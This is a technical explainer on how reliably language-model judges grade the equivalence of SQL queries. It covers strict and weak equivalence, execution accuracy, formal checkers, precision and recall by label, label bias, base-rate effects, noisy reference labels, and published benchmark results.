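# How Reliable Language Models Are as Graders of Structured Outputs: Precision and Recall on Equivalent and Inequivalent Cases

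## How equivalence grading works and how a grader is scored

An LLM judge, or grader, is a large language model that labels another system's output. Developers use these judges on structured outputs, which are answers in a formal notation whose meaning can be checked, such as database queries, computer programs and mathematical expressions. The judge usually decides whether an output is equivalent to a reference that someone has supplied and believes to be correct. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from text-to-SQL, the task of translating ordinary-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Judges there often appear very precise when they label two queries equivalent and much less precise when they label them inequivalent. Whether the judge's errors explain that gap depends on how "equivalent" is defined and what the scores count.

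### Two pairs of queries

A shop keeps its stock in a table called products:

| name | category | price |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Home | 40 |
| Kettle | Home | 150 |
| Radio | Electronics | 120 |

Two queries that look different both list the shop's categories:

```
SELECT DISTINCT category FROM products
SELECT category FROM products GROUP BY category
```

DISTINCT drops repeated rows, and GROUP BY returns one row for each category, so the two queries return the same results whatever data the table holds.

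Another two queries differ by a single character:

```
SELECT name FROM products WHERE price > 100
SELECT name FROM products WHERE price >= 100
```

On the three products above they agree as well. They part once the shop stocks a cable that costs exactly 100:

| Query | Result on the three products | Result after adding the cable (Electronics, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DISTINCT category | Home, Electronics | Home, Electronics |
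| GROUP BY category | Home, Electronics | Home, Electronics |
| price > 100 | Kettle, Radio | Kettle, Radio |
| price >= 100 | Kettle, Radio | Kettle, Radio, Cable |

*Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists the DISTINCT pattern as equivalent and the price pattern as inequivalent in its catalogue of SQL pairs.

### Strict and weak equivalence

*Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?* (Singh and Bedathur, 2024) strictly defines two SQL queries as equivalent if they return identical results on every valid instance of a database schema (the declaration of its tables, columns and rules). A single valid instance on which the results differ makes them inequivalent. Matching results on any number of test databases can't prove equivalence, and no algorithm can decide the question for arbitrary SQL.

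Whether two queries are equivalent depends on what counts as a "valid" database and as "identical" results. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) gives an example in which one query lists the distinct names of a shop's VIP customers, and the other lists a name once for each VIP customer who has it. Their results differ only when two VIP customers share a name. If the schema forbade shared names, the queries would return the same results on every valid database and would be equivalent. They would also count as equivalent for a grader that ignores repeated rows. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, ignores repeated rows by default.

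People make this mistake too. The catalogue by Zeng and colleagues lists two queries as equivalent that both label employees as active or inactive. The first marks an employee active if a field equals 1 and inactive otherwise. The second collects the employees with a 1, then those with a 0, and combines the lists. An employee whose field is empty appears as inactive in the first result and is missing from the second.

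Weak equivalence is a looser standard. Zeng and colleagues call two queries weakly equivalent if they will most likely give the same results on the data in practical use, or if trivial edits would make them equivalent given the user's intent. In their example, a user asks for the top three restaurants in New York. One query returns the names and the other returns the names with their average ratings, and most people who asked would be happy with either.

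The right standard depends on how the query will be used. A program that replaces slow queries with faster ones without human review needs strict equivalence. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which roughly a third of more than 3,100 rewrites proposed by language models returned different results from the original. For an analyst exploring sales figures, rejecting a useful query can be worse than accepting one with a harmless flaw. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) uses a similarly tolerant main metric, which ignores column names and allows extra columns in any order as long as the number of rows matches. The restaurant pair is inequivalent under the strict standard but equivalent under the weak one, so a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used to label the pairs.

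### Ways to grade an output

The simplest grader compares text. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that exact matching gives a score of zero when two queries differ only in the order of their conditions. Comparing syntax trees, which represent each query's grammatical structure, works better. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), which describes a text-to-SQL system for financial data, first standardises aliases, date functions and the order of joins, and this step settles almost 60% of its cases. A match after careful standardising is good evidence of equivalence, but a mismatch is very weak evidence of inequivalence, because the DISTINCT and GROUP BY queries would also fail to match.

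Execution accuracy, the dominant measure on text-to-SQL benchmarks, runs a generated query P and a reference query Q on a test database D and compares the results. In BIRD's version, P scores 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, and 0 otherwise.

This measure can accept wrong queries and reject correct ones. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the request is for sales staff who earn more than $50,000. A query that omits the salary condition is wrong, but it passes if everyone in the test database's sales department earns more than that. A comparison that includes column names rejects a correct query that labels its count of orders TotalOrders where the reference has OrderCount.

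The first failure is common. Klopfenstein and colleagues took BIRD queries that had passed execution and searched for databases on which they would return different results from their references. The accuracy of the method that had ranked first by execution fell from 71.32% to 57.82%, which means that 207 of its 1,533 queries had passed although they differ from the reference. The error can be in the reference rather than the generated query. One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. Both queries returned 28 August 1989, but the reference has a faulty filter that includes patients with a reading of "+-", who should be excluded.

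The second failure can be just as large when results vary for reasons unrelated to the query's logic. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested SQL with AI operators, which call an AI model from inside the query. Execution accuracy accepted only 36% of the correct queries on one database system and 25% on another.

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) proposes running the queries on a set of databases chosen to expose differences, which lets fewer wrong queries through. This still requires databases and a reference to compare against, and *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that questions from live users come without a reference.

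Formal equivalence checkers use logical reasoning instead of a test database. Some are provers, which certify that two queries agree on every database but handle only restricted kinds of SQL. Others are refuters, which search for a database on which the queries disagree. Klopfenstein and colleagues give a small example of a refuter. One query selects rows whose id is greater than 1, the other selects rows whose id is greater than 2, and the table is limited to one row. The checker represents the unknown id as x and sets three conditions: the first query returns the row exactly when x > 1, the second returns it exactly when x > 2, and the two results differ. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, finds x = 2, so a table containing that single row is a counterexample. Their tool then runs both queries on the counterexample in a real database to confirm that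 the results differ. If the solver finds nothing, the tool allows another row and tries again, up to five rows per table.

A refuter gives stronger evidence when it finds a counterexample than when it finds none. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) proves that, for one such tool, any counterexample found establishes inequivalence. It also proves that the tool will find a counterexample if one exists within the size limit, provided that the tool supports the SQL in question and its solver can handle it. But the tool can miss inequivalent pairs whose counterexamples exceed the limit, as a search limited to one row would with the two VIP queries. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* reports that in one test suite, a fifth of the pairs that a refuter had passed as "checked" are inequivalent, and that two of these need more than a thousand rows to show the difference. Formal tools also cannot handle many everyday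 queries.

An LLM judge can be given any pair of queries, with or without a database. Singh and Bedathur's basic prompt defines the task, lists the tables, columns and keys, shows the two queries and asks for an answer of "Equivalent" or "Non Equivalent". Some models give rambling replies, so a second model labels each response as one of those answers or "Unknown". Zeng and colleagues add the user's original question, rules for the application and worked examples, and can also include the results of running both queries. Their judge gives its reasoning and then a verdict. Because verdicts can change from run to run, they run the judge three times, and if the verdicts disagree they may run it up to five times and take the majority. One of their prompts asks the judge to invent a small database, work out the result of each query, then change the data and try again. The judge is then searching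 for a counterexample as a refuter does, but in prose and without the refuter's guarantee.

Other judges get different evidence. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) audits a judge that receives the schema, the question, the generated SQL and the first ten rows of the result, but no reference query. It answers "faithful", "minor issue" or "unfaithful". In *FlinkEval* (2026), a benchmark for queries over continuously arriving data, judges receive the question, the table definitions, both queries and both outputs, and answer "pass", "maybe" or "fail". To reduce the three verdicts to two, Liu and colleagues count a minor issue as faithful, while *FlinkEval* counts "maybe" as not passing. A judge that often chooses the middle verdict would look lenient under the first rule and harsh under the second.

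The choice of grader can affect whether a benchmark score rises or falls. *FLEX* (Kim, 2025) replaced execution accuracy with an LLM-based metric designed to match expert judgement, and scores rose by more than 2.6 points on average, whereas the search by Klopfenstein and colleagues lowered them. These results are compatible. Kim attributes most of the underestimation to faulty benchmark annotations, and a judge that considers the question may accept a correct answer even when the annotation is wrong, while a refuter assumes the reference is correct.

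In practice, developers combine graders. The financial system in *From Benchmarks to Production* first compares outputs using execution and syntax trees, then sends the roughly 40% of comparisons these leave unresolved to an LLM judge. On a validated sample, the judge agrees with people at least 94% of the time, but this rate doesn't show whether its errors were accepting inequivalent outputs or rejecting equivalent ones.

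### Scoring the judge

Suppose a judge grades 100 outputs, of which 80 are equivalent to their references and 20 are not. Each output already has a reference label, which is treated as true and may come from people, execution or a formal proof. The judge flags an output by grading it "inequivalent." Flagging an equivalent output is a false alarm, and accepting an inequivalent one is a missed error.

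| | Judge accepts ("equivalent") | Judge flags ("inequivalent") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly equivalent | 72 | 8 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Truly inequivalent | 2 (missed errors) | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Precision on a label is how often the grader is correct when it assigns that label, calculated down a column. Recall on a label is how often the grader assigns that label when it is the correct one, calculated along a row.

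- Precision on "equivalent": 72 / 74 = 97.3%
- Recall on "equivalent": 72 / 80 = 90%
- Precision on "inequivalent": 18 / 26 = 69.2%
- Recall on "inequivalent": 18 / 20 = 90%

This judge correctly grades about nine in ten equivalent outputs and about nine in ten inequivalent ones. The outputs it accepts are almost always equivalent, but nearly a third of those it flags are false alarms. This difference arises because the error share, the proportion of all outputs that are truly inequivalent, is only 20%.

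Each kind of mistake enters two of the four rates. False alarms sit in the "flags" column and the "truly equivalent" row, so they lower precision on "inequivalent" and recall on "equivalent". Missed errors sit in the "accepts" column and the "truly inequivalent" row, so they lower precision on "equivalent" and recall on "inequivalent". Doubling each in turn makes the pattern visible:

| | Precision, "equivalent" | Recall, "equivalent" | Precision, "inequivalent" | Recall, "inequivalent" |
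|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 97.3% | 90% | 69.2% | 90% |
| 16 false alarms instead of 8 | 97.0% | 80% | 52.9% | 90% |
| 4 missed errors instead of 2 | 94.7% | 90% | 66.7% | 80% |

Each new mistake also slightly lowers the other precision, because it removes a correct verdict from the opposite column. False alarms don't affect recall on "inequivalent", and missed errors don't affect recall on "equivalent".

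### Which label is "positive"

Many papers report these mistakes as false positives and false negatives, but what those terms mean depends on which label the writer calls positive, and this varies even within text-to-SQL. A wrong query can pass because its result happens to match the reference's. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* calls this a false positive, while *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024) calls it a false negative. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses "false negative" for the opposite mistake, in which a correct output fails because of column order or data type.

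The meaning of false negative and false positive rates also depends on which label a paper treats as positive. Liu and colleagues treat "faithful" as positive, so the false negative rate of 77.1% they report for their original judge on one set of cases means that it flagged 77.1% of the queries that people had found faithful. Its rate of missed errors on the same set was 14.3%, reported as the false positive rate. A reader who thinks of an error as the positive would misread the 77.1% as showing that the judge missed most of the errors. "Recall on inequivalent" means the same thing whichever label a paper treats as positive.

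## What theory predicts about errors on each label

We can predict some of the difference between a judge's two labels without testing a judge, from the logic of what it takes to establish each label and the arithmetic of how common errors are.

### What each label requires

Two queries are inequivalent if they return different results on even one database. *Bound to be Complete* gives an example with a table of hotels. The shorter query lists the hotels with fewer than four stars, and the longer query lists the same hotels and then appends every hotel that costs less than 500. If the table holds only a five-star hotel priced at 300, the longer query returns that hotel and the shorter one returns nothing. Running both queries on this table is enough to confirm that they are inequivalent, whatever they return on other databases.

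Proving that two SQL queries are equivalent requires an argument that covers every valid database, and there are infinitely many. A program could work through the databases in order of size and run both queries on each. It would eventually find a counterexample if the queries were inequivalent, but would run forever without proving equivalence if they were equivalent. The problem is undecidable for SQL in general, so no program can give the right answer for every pair of queries.

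It can be avoided for some restricted kinds of query. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves that if two queries of certain simple kinds are inequivalent, they disagree on some database with at most 2^w × |Q| rows, where |Q| is the number of times a query refers to a table and w is the number of columns it reads that affect how often a result is repeated. The two VIP queries refer to one table and use one such column, so the limit is two rows, the size of their counterexample. For queries of these kinds, a search that reaches the limit without finding a counterexample proves equivalence.

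An LLM judge usually has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so its errors depend heavily on its default verdict. Suppose it accepts whenever it fails to find a difference. Given the price > 100 and price >= 100 queries, it might try the shop's three original products, see matching results and accept. If such a judge finds a counterexample for 60% of inequivalent pairs and never invents one, its recall is 60% on "inequivalent" and 100% on "equivalent". Every pair it labels "inequivalent" is labeled correctly, so its only errors are the inequivalent pairs it accepts.

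A judge that flags any visible difference makes the opposite mistake. The DISTINCT and GROUP BY queries look quite different but are equivalent, while the two price queries differ by one character and are not. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, likewise point out that changing two words of a scientific claim can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it as it was. They asked seven judges whether claims went beyond their evidence, and set the cut-offs so that the judges kept their verdicts after at least 90% of harmless edits. The judges kept them after 94.5% of those edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence of a good judge, because a judge that gives the same verdict every time would be perfectly stable.

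### One-sided checks

Some checks are safe in one direction by design. If two queries have identical text, they are equivalent, barring queries whose results vary from run to run. A mismatch is much less informative, as counts from Singh and Bedathur show. They describe 1,034 pairs built from Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark, each consisting of a reference query and a generated one. Of these, 460 match exactly. The other 574 comprise 385 equivalent pairs and 189 inequivalent ones. Treating every mismatch as a flag would give these scores:

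- Precision on "equivalent": 460 / 460 = 100%
- Recall on "equivalent": 460 / 845 = 54%
- Precision on "inequivalent": 189 / 574 = 33%
- Recall on "inequivalent": 189 / 189 = 100%

Flagging every pair that isn't an exact match catches all the errors, but two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. It makes more sense to accept the exact matches and send the other 574 pairs to another grader. Errors make up 33% of the pairs that grader receives, compared with 18% of the full set.

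Provers can err only in the same direction. *Bound to be Complete* describes a prover called SQLSolver, which turns a pair of queries into a formula covering every way they could differ, along with some ways that cannot occur. The queries are equivalent if the formula has no solution, but may or may not be equivalent if it has one. Refuters, such as the one in *VeriEQL* (2024), can err only in the other direction, by missing real differences.

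A check can also make errors almost entirely in one direction. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, scored models' answers to factual questions by comparing them with lists of accepted answers, allowing for small differences in spelling. A human review of 1,200 of these scores found few false matches (1.3%) but many missed ones (30.1%). Over half of the missed matches occurred because the list left out a correct answer, and about a third because the model's answer was wordy.

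### Ability and label bias

An LLM judge can make errors on either label. Its errors depend on how well it can tell equivalent from inequivalent outputs, and on how much evidence of a difference it requires before it labels an output inequivalent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two factors.

We can model the judge as giving each output a suspicion score and flagging every output that scores above a threshold. Inequivalent outputs tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. The judge's ability, d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Its threshold determines its label bias, the tendency to favour one label regardless of the case.

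The table below keeps ability fixed at a d′ of 2.12 and varies only the threshold. It assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. A stricter judge has a lower threshold and flags more cases.

| Threshold | Recall on "equivalent" | Recall on "inequivalent" | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 69% | 95% | 0.64 |
| Balanced | 86% | 86% | 0.71 |
| Slightly lenient | 90% | 80% | 0.70 |
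| Very lenient | 98% | 55% | 0.53 |

Making the judge stricter reduces missed errors and adds false alarms. With the same ability but a different threshold, the judge could catch 95% of inequivalent outputs, so someone who saw only the "very lenient" row might wrongly conclude that it is bad at recognising them.

The last column combines the two recalls:

Youden's J = recall on "equivalent" + recall on "inequivalent" − 1

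Youden's J is the judge's recall on equivalent outputs plus its recall on inequivalent outputs, minus 1. This equals the share of inequivalent outputs the judge flags minus the share of equivalent outputs it flags. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one that flags 30% of outputs at random, since 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. A negative score means the judge flags equivalent outputs more often than inequivalent ones, so reversing its verdicts would make the score positive.

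*New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* traces J to a 1950 proposal by Youden for assessing diagnostic tests, and notes that it suits cases where the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious. J changes with the threshold, as the table shows, so it doesn't measure ability alone. Two judges compared at their default thresholds may differ mainly in label bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* addresses this by asking each judge for a graded score and applying a range of thresholds, which shows the full trade-off between the two kinds of mistake.

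Experiments show that a language model's threshold can shift a lot for reasons unrelated to the output it is grading. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Some recommendations broke one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed it. The researchers varied only how the reviews were labelled and an account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. Across the five models, detection of bad recommendations stayed above 99%, but in the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the account became more detailed. The researchers suggest that models may treat "not confirmed" as "wrong", which is the reverse of accepting an output whenever they find no difference. Because detection was so close to 100%, the experiment can't rule out that the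 models' ability to tell good recommendations from bad also changed.

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tests for changes in both threshold and ability. Three models checked solutions to maths problems, sometimes after a prompt that already contained a finished check and repair of a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, the earlier repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. This could mean that the models had become better at judging solutions or just less willing to report errors, so they were also tested on 929 faulty solutions. The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in ability remained significant, although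 that test was only half as sensitive and could have missed a small improvement.

Leniency happened to help here. The researchers inspected 50 of one model's original false alarms and found that 41 were wrong, eight were defensible under a stricter reading, and one pointed to a probable mistake in the reference label.

Telling a judge how common a label is can also move its threshold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. The threshold moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, no shift could be seen because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Changing the order of the two answer options also shifted the threshold, while the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart changed less and in no consistent direction. Label bias therefore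 depends on the prompt as well as the model. Saying in the prompt that errors are rare could make an SQL judge miss more of them. The increase could perhaps be larger than the rarity of errors justifies, because five of the six models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, responded more strongly to the stated share than an ideal observer would.

Other settings affect both the threshold and the measured ability. Cacioli expected temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to shift only the threshold, but it changed both.

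Label bias can favour either verdict. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models assessing feedback on faulty high school programs correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their J was below 0.25. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports the opposite bias. Programs written by nineteen models to check the work of AI agents accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

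### How the error share changes precision

Precision depends on the two recalls and on the error share, which is a property of the sample. Let a be recall on "equivalent", b recall on "inequivalent" and e the error share. Among all the outputs, the judge's verdicts divide as follows:

- Correct acceptances: (1 − e) × a
- False alarms: (1 − e) × (1 − a)
- Correct flags: e × b
- Missed errors: e × (1 − b)

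The two precisions follow:

- Precision on "equivalent" = (1 − e)a / [(1 − e)a + e(1 − b)]
- Precision on "inequivalent" = eb / [eb + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

Take the slightly lenient judge, whose recall is 0.90 on "equivalent" and 0.80 on "inequivalent", and give it 1,000 outputs at each of four error shares:

| Error share | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision on "inequivalent" | Correct acceptances | Missed errors | Precision on "equivalent" |
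|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 0.89 | 450 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 0.67 | 720 | 40 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 0.30 | 855 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 0.07 | 891 | 2 | 0.998 |

The judge is the same in every row, but as errors become rarer, there are fewer of them to flag and more equivalent outputs to flag by mistake. When 1% of outputs contain errors, more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

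The judge's own contribution is easier to see in odds. This judge flags 80% of inequivalent outputs and 10% of equivalent ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by eight. At a 20% error share, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, which is a precision of 0.67. At 1%, it raises them only from 1:99 to 8:99. The judge accepts 90% of equivalent outputs and 20% of inequivalent ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds of equivalence by 4.5. By this measure, flags are stronger evidence than acceptances, even though they are less precise in three of the four rows. The two precisions are equal when the error share is about 43%, and flags are more precise above that.

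Equal recall on the two labels doesn't make their precision equal, as the earlier example of 100 outputs showed. When recall is 0.85 on both labels and 20% of the outputs are inequivalent, precision is 0.96 on "equivalent" and 0.59 on "inequivalent".

A judge can have high precision on "equivalent" without reading the queries. At a 5% error share, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.95, although its J is zero. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which one model keeps generating answers until another accepts one. It defines "verifier gain" as the precision of the accepted answers minus the share of answers that were correct to begin with, so a judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero. The judge in the table gains 32 percentage points at a 50% error share but less than one point at 1%, where its precision on "equivalent" is highest.

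Precision can also be higher for the judge with the lower J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses, and 32% of its flags are correct. The second catches 57% and clears 92%, and 41% of its flags are correct. The second judge also has higher accuracy, but its J is 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the first.

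All these calculations hold the two recalls fixed while the error share changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the corresponding rates for medical tests as stable for practical purposes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* is more cautious. It cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found that a test's recall varied with how common the condition was. The type of patient also matters. A positive exercise test for coronary artery disease multiplied the odds of disease by 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure and by 17 in those with lower blood pressure.

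The mix of cases can affect SQL judges in the same way. Suppose a judge accepts all 460 exact matches in Singh and Bedathur's set and 90% of the other 385 equivalent pairs. Its recall on "equivalent" is 95% over the whole set, but 90% if a text comparison removes the exact matches first. The formulas reliably predict results on a new sample only if its equivalent and inequivalent cases are about as hard as those used to measure the recalls.

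### When the reference labels are wrong

Mistakes in the reference labels can make a good judge look bad, especially when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are truly inequivalent, and the people labelling them get 2% of each class wrong. They label one of the 50 inequivalent outputs "equivalent" and 19 of the 950 equivalent outputs "inequivalent". A perfect judge, scored against these labels, gets the following result:

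| | Judge accepts | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled equivalent | 931 | 1 | 932 |
| Labelled inequivalent | 19 | 49 | 68 |

The grader has made no mistakes, but its apparent recall is 49 / 68, or 0.72, on "inequivalent" and 0.999 on "equivalent", so it seems to have a strong bias towards "equivalent".

This happens because the labellers are imperfect and errors are rare. Their recall is 0.98 on both labels, but only 72% of their "inequivalent" labels are correct. The perfect judge marks the other 28% "equivalent", and each of these counts as a missed error. With the same labellers, the judge's apparent recall on "inequivalent" would be 0.92 if 20% of cases were errors and 0.33 if 1% were. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds the same pattern in medicine, where an imperfect reference standard distorts a test's measured recall less on sick patients and more on healthy ones as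 the condition becomes more common.

How labelling errors distort an imperfect judge's scores depends on whether the judge and the labellers make the same mistakes. If the mistakes of the earlier judge, with recalls of 0.90 and 0.80, are unrelated to the labellers', it flags about 39 of the 49 real errors labelled "inequivalent" and about two of the 19 equivalent outputs with that label. Its apparent recall on "inequivalent" falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If it instead flags all 19 of those equivalent outputs and accepts the one error that the labellers accepted, its apparent recall rises to 0.87. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also warns that an imperfect standard can make a test look worse or better than it is. Shared mistakes are plausible in SQL, where a person and a model can both overlook how a query treats an employee whose status field is empty.

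Labels that come from running queries can be wrong mainly by marking inequivalent queries as equivalent, because inequivalent queries sometimes return the same results on the test data. Suppose execution misses five of the 50 errors and mislabels none of the equivalent outputs. A perfect judge still has an apparent recall of 100% on "inequivalent", because it flags all 45 errors labeled "inequivalent". It also flags the five missed errors, which count as false alarms, so its apparent precision on "inequivalent" drops to 90%.

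If the labellers' recall on each label is known, simple algebra can recover the true number of errors. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the formula for medical tests. In the example with 68 "inequivalent" and 932 "equivalent" labels, the labellers' recall on "equivalent" is 0.98 and their J is 0.96, so the estimate is (0.98 × 1,000 − 932) / 0.96 = 50. The estimate is sensitive to those inputs. Assuming a recall of 0.99 on both labels would raise it to about 59 errors.

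## Tests on SQL query pairs with known labels

Researchers can measure a judge's recall on each label directly by giving it query pairs whose labels they already know. The most detailed SQL tests of this kind used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed those, so the scores are out of date, but they still show how differently a judge can perform on the two labels.

### An early test on five pairs

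In *LLM-SQL-Solver*, Zhao, Lim and colleagues (2023) tested three OpenAI models on five pairs of inequivalent queries. One pair contains the COUNT bug, a real mistake in rewriting queries. Both queries look for parts whose stock equals the number of shipments before a given date. The first counts the shipments separately for each part, so a part with no shipments has a count of zero. The second builds a table of counts from the list of shipments, so a part with no shipments is missing from it. If such a part also has zero stock, only the first query returns it.

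The researchers compared two prompts. In "Counter Example", they asked the model to look for a database on which the queries return different results, and then decide whether the queries are equivalent. In "Miniature and Mull", they asked it to run both queries on a simple database first, and then consider whether changing the data would make the results differ. GPT-4 Turbo scored three out of five with Counter Example and five with Miniature and Mull, while GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from four to five. GPT-4 scored four with both prompts and missed the COUNT bug each time.

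These scores can't show whether Miniature and Mull makes a model a better judge, because all five pairs are inequivalent. A prompt that only made the model more likely to call pairs inequivalent would also raise the score, and a judge that called every pair inequivalent would get a perfect score.

A second experiment included both equivalent and inequivalent queries. Three text-to-SQL systems answered Spider's 1,034 development questions, and the researchers compared the models' verdicts with execution accuracy. For the weakest system, GPT-4 Turbo with Miniature and Mull was stricter than execution, accepting 576 queries where execution accepted 725. The two agreed on 78.3% of the queries. These figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo accepted about 74% of the queries that execution accepted and rejected about 88% of those that execution rejected.

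Many of GPT-4 Turbo's extra flags were probably correct. Three SQL experts reviewed ten of the disagreements for one system and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on all ten. For the other two systems, they agreed with it on seven of ten and five of ten. For example, GPT-4 Turbo distinguished a query that sorts a table and takes the top row from one that returns every row with the highest value, which can be several. Execution misses this difference when the test data has no ties for the highest value. But GPT-4 Turbo sometimes missed small differences in column names, such as song_name and name.

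*Exploring the Use of LLMs for SQL Equivalence Checking* (Singh and Bedathur, 2024), an earlier version of *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?*, calls the metric in *LLM-SQL-Solver* potentially misleading. The main table in *LLM-SQL-Solver* gives the share of queries each judge accepts, which is a score for the text-to-SQL system. The paper's agreement rates do measure the judge, but they combine false alarms with missed errors. Singh and Bedathur instead report accuracy separately for equivalent and inequivalent pairs, which gives the recall for each class.

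### Five models on three sets of pairs

Their three sets differ in where the labels come from:

- Calcite has 232 pairs, which come from the rewrite rules of Apache Calcite, a framework for optimising queries. All of them count as equivalent.
- Spider+DIN is the set of Spider pairs described earlier without its exact matches, which leaves 385 equivalent and 189 inequivalent pairs. The generated queries come from a text-to-SQL system called DIN-SQL. The labels come from execution on test databases, so some "equivalent" labels may be wrong.
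- SQLEquiQuest has 499 pairs from a take-home assignment in a university database course. Its five questions about baseball records become steadily harder. Instructors wrote the reference queries and teaching assistants verified them.

The researchers tested two sizes of Code Llama, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro with four prompts. The basic prompt asks only for a verdict. The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to explain each query before deciding, and a two-stage version gets the explanations in one call and the verdict in another. The few-shot prompt adds four solved examples, two for each label. The researchers treated "Unknown" responses as negative. If "negative" means "inequivalent", these responses lower a model's recall on equivalent pairs and raise it on inequivalent ones.

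The results on Spider+DIN show a strong bias towards "equivalent" in every model except GPT-4:

| Model | Basic: recall on "equivalent" | Basic: recall on "inequivalent" | Basic: J | Few-shot: recall on "equivalent" | Few-shot: recall on "inequivalent" | Few-shot: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-7B | 0.888 | 0.032 | −0.08 | 0.862 | 0.302 | 0.16 |
| Code Llama-13B | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.966 | 0.190 | 0.16 |
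| GPT-3.5 | 0.948 | 0.153 | 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.566 | 0.37 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.982 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.906 | 0.328 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.54 | 0.919 | 0.672 | 0.59 |

With the basic prompt, Code Llama-13B correctly labelled one of the 189 inequivalent pairs and Gemini-Pro six. Their near-perfect recall on "equivalent" is almost no evidence that they could compare queries, because a program that always answered "equivalent" would have recall at least as high. The researchers suspected that the weaker models were just answering "yes", so they asked whether the queries were *not* equivalent. The verdicts hardly changed, which suggests that the models favoured "equivalent" rather than the word "yes".

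The four examples raised J for every model, mostly by improving recall on inequivalent pairs. Part of the gain may have come from models inferring the share of inequivalent pairs from the examples, half of which were inequivalent.

The ranking reverses on Calcite, where Code Llama-13B accepted 99% of the pairs with the basic prompt and GPT-4 only 69%. Calcite has no inequivalent pairs, so it can't rank the judges, and Singh and Bedathur don't treat this result as a good indicator of GPT-4's overall performance. But GPT-4 still wrongly rejected 31% of these pairs, compared with 13% of the equivalent pairs in Spider+DIN, so its recall on equivalent pairs will probably be nearer 69% when it checks query rewrites.

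GPT-4 had lower recall on both labels on SQLEquiQuest than on Spider+DIN, with 0.710 on "equivalent" and 0.458 on "inequivalent", for a J of 0.17. Gemini-Pro again favored "equivalent", with recalls of 0.984 and 0.083 and a J of 0.07. GPT-4 still distinguished the two labels better than Gemini-Pro did, but much less well than it had on Spider+DIN.

### Logical plans and fine-tuning

Singh and Bedathur also tried adding each query's logical plan, an unoptimised step-by-step outline of the operations the database would perform. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the plans raised J for all five models on Spider+DIN. Gemini-Pro's J rose from 0.10 to 0.22, while GPT-4's rose only from 0.59 to 0.61.

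With the few-shot prompt, J fell for every model except Gemini-Pro, and GPT-4's dropped to 0.40. Code Llama-7B's recall on "inequivalent" rose from 0.302 to 0.529, but its recall on "equivalent" fell from 0.862 to 0.623. Its J barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.15, because the plans had mostly made it more likely to label any pair "inequivalent".

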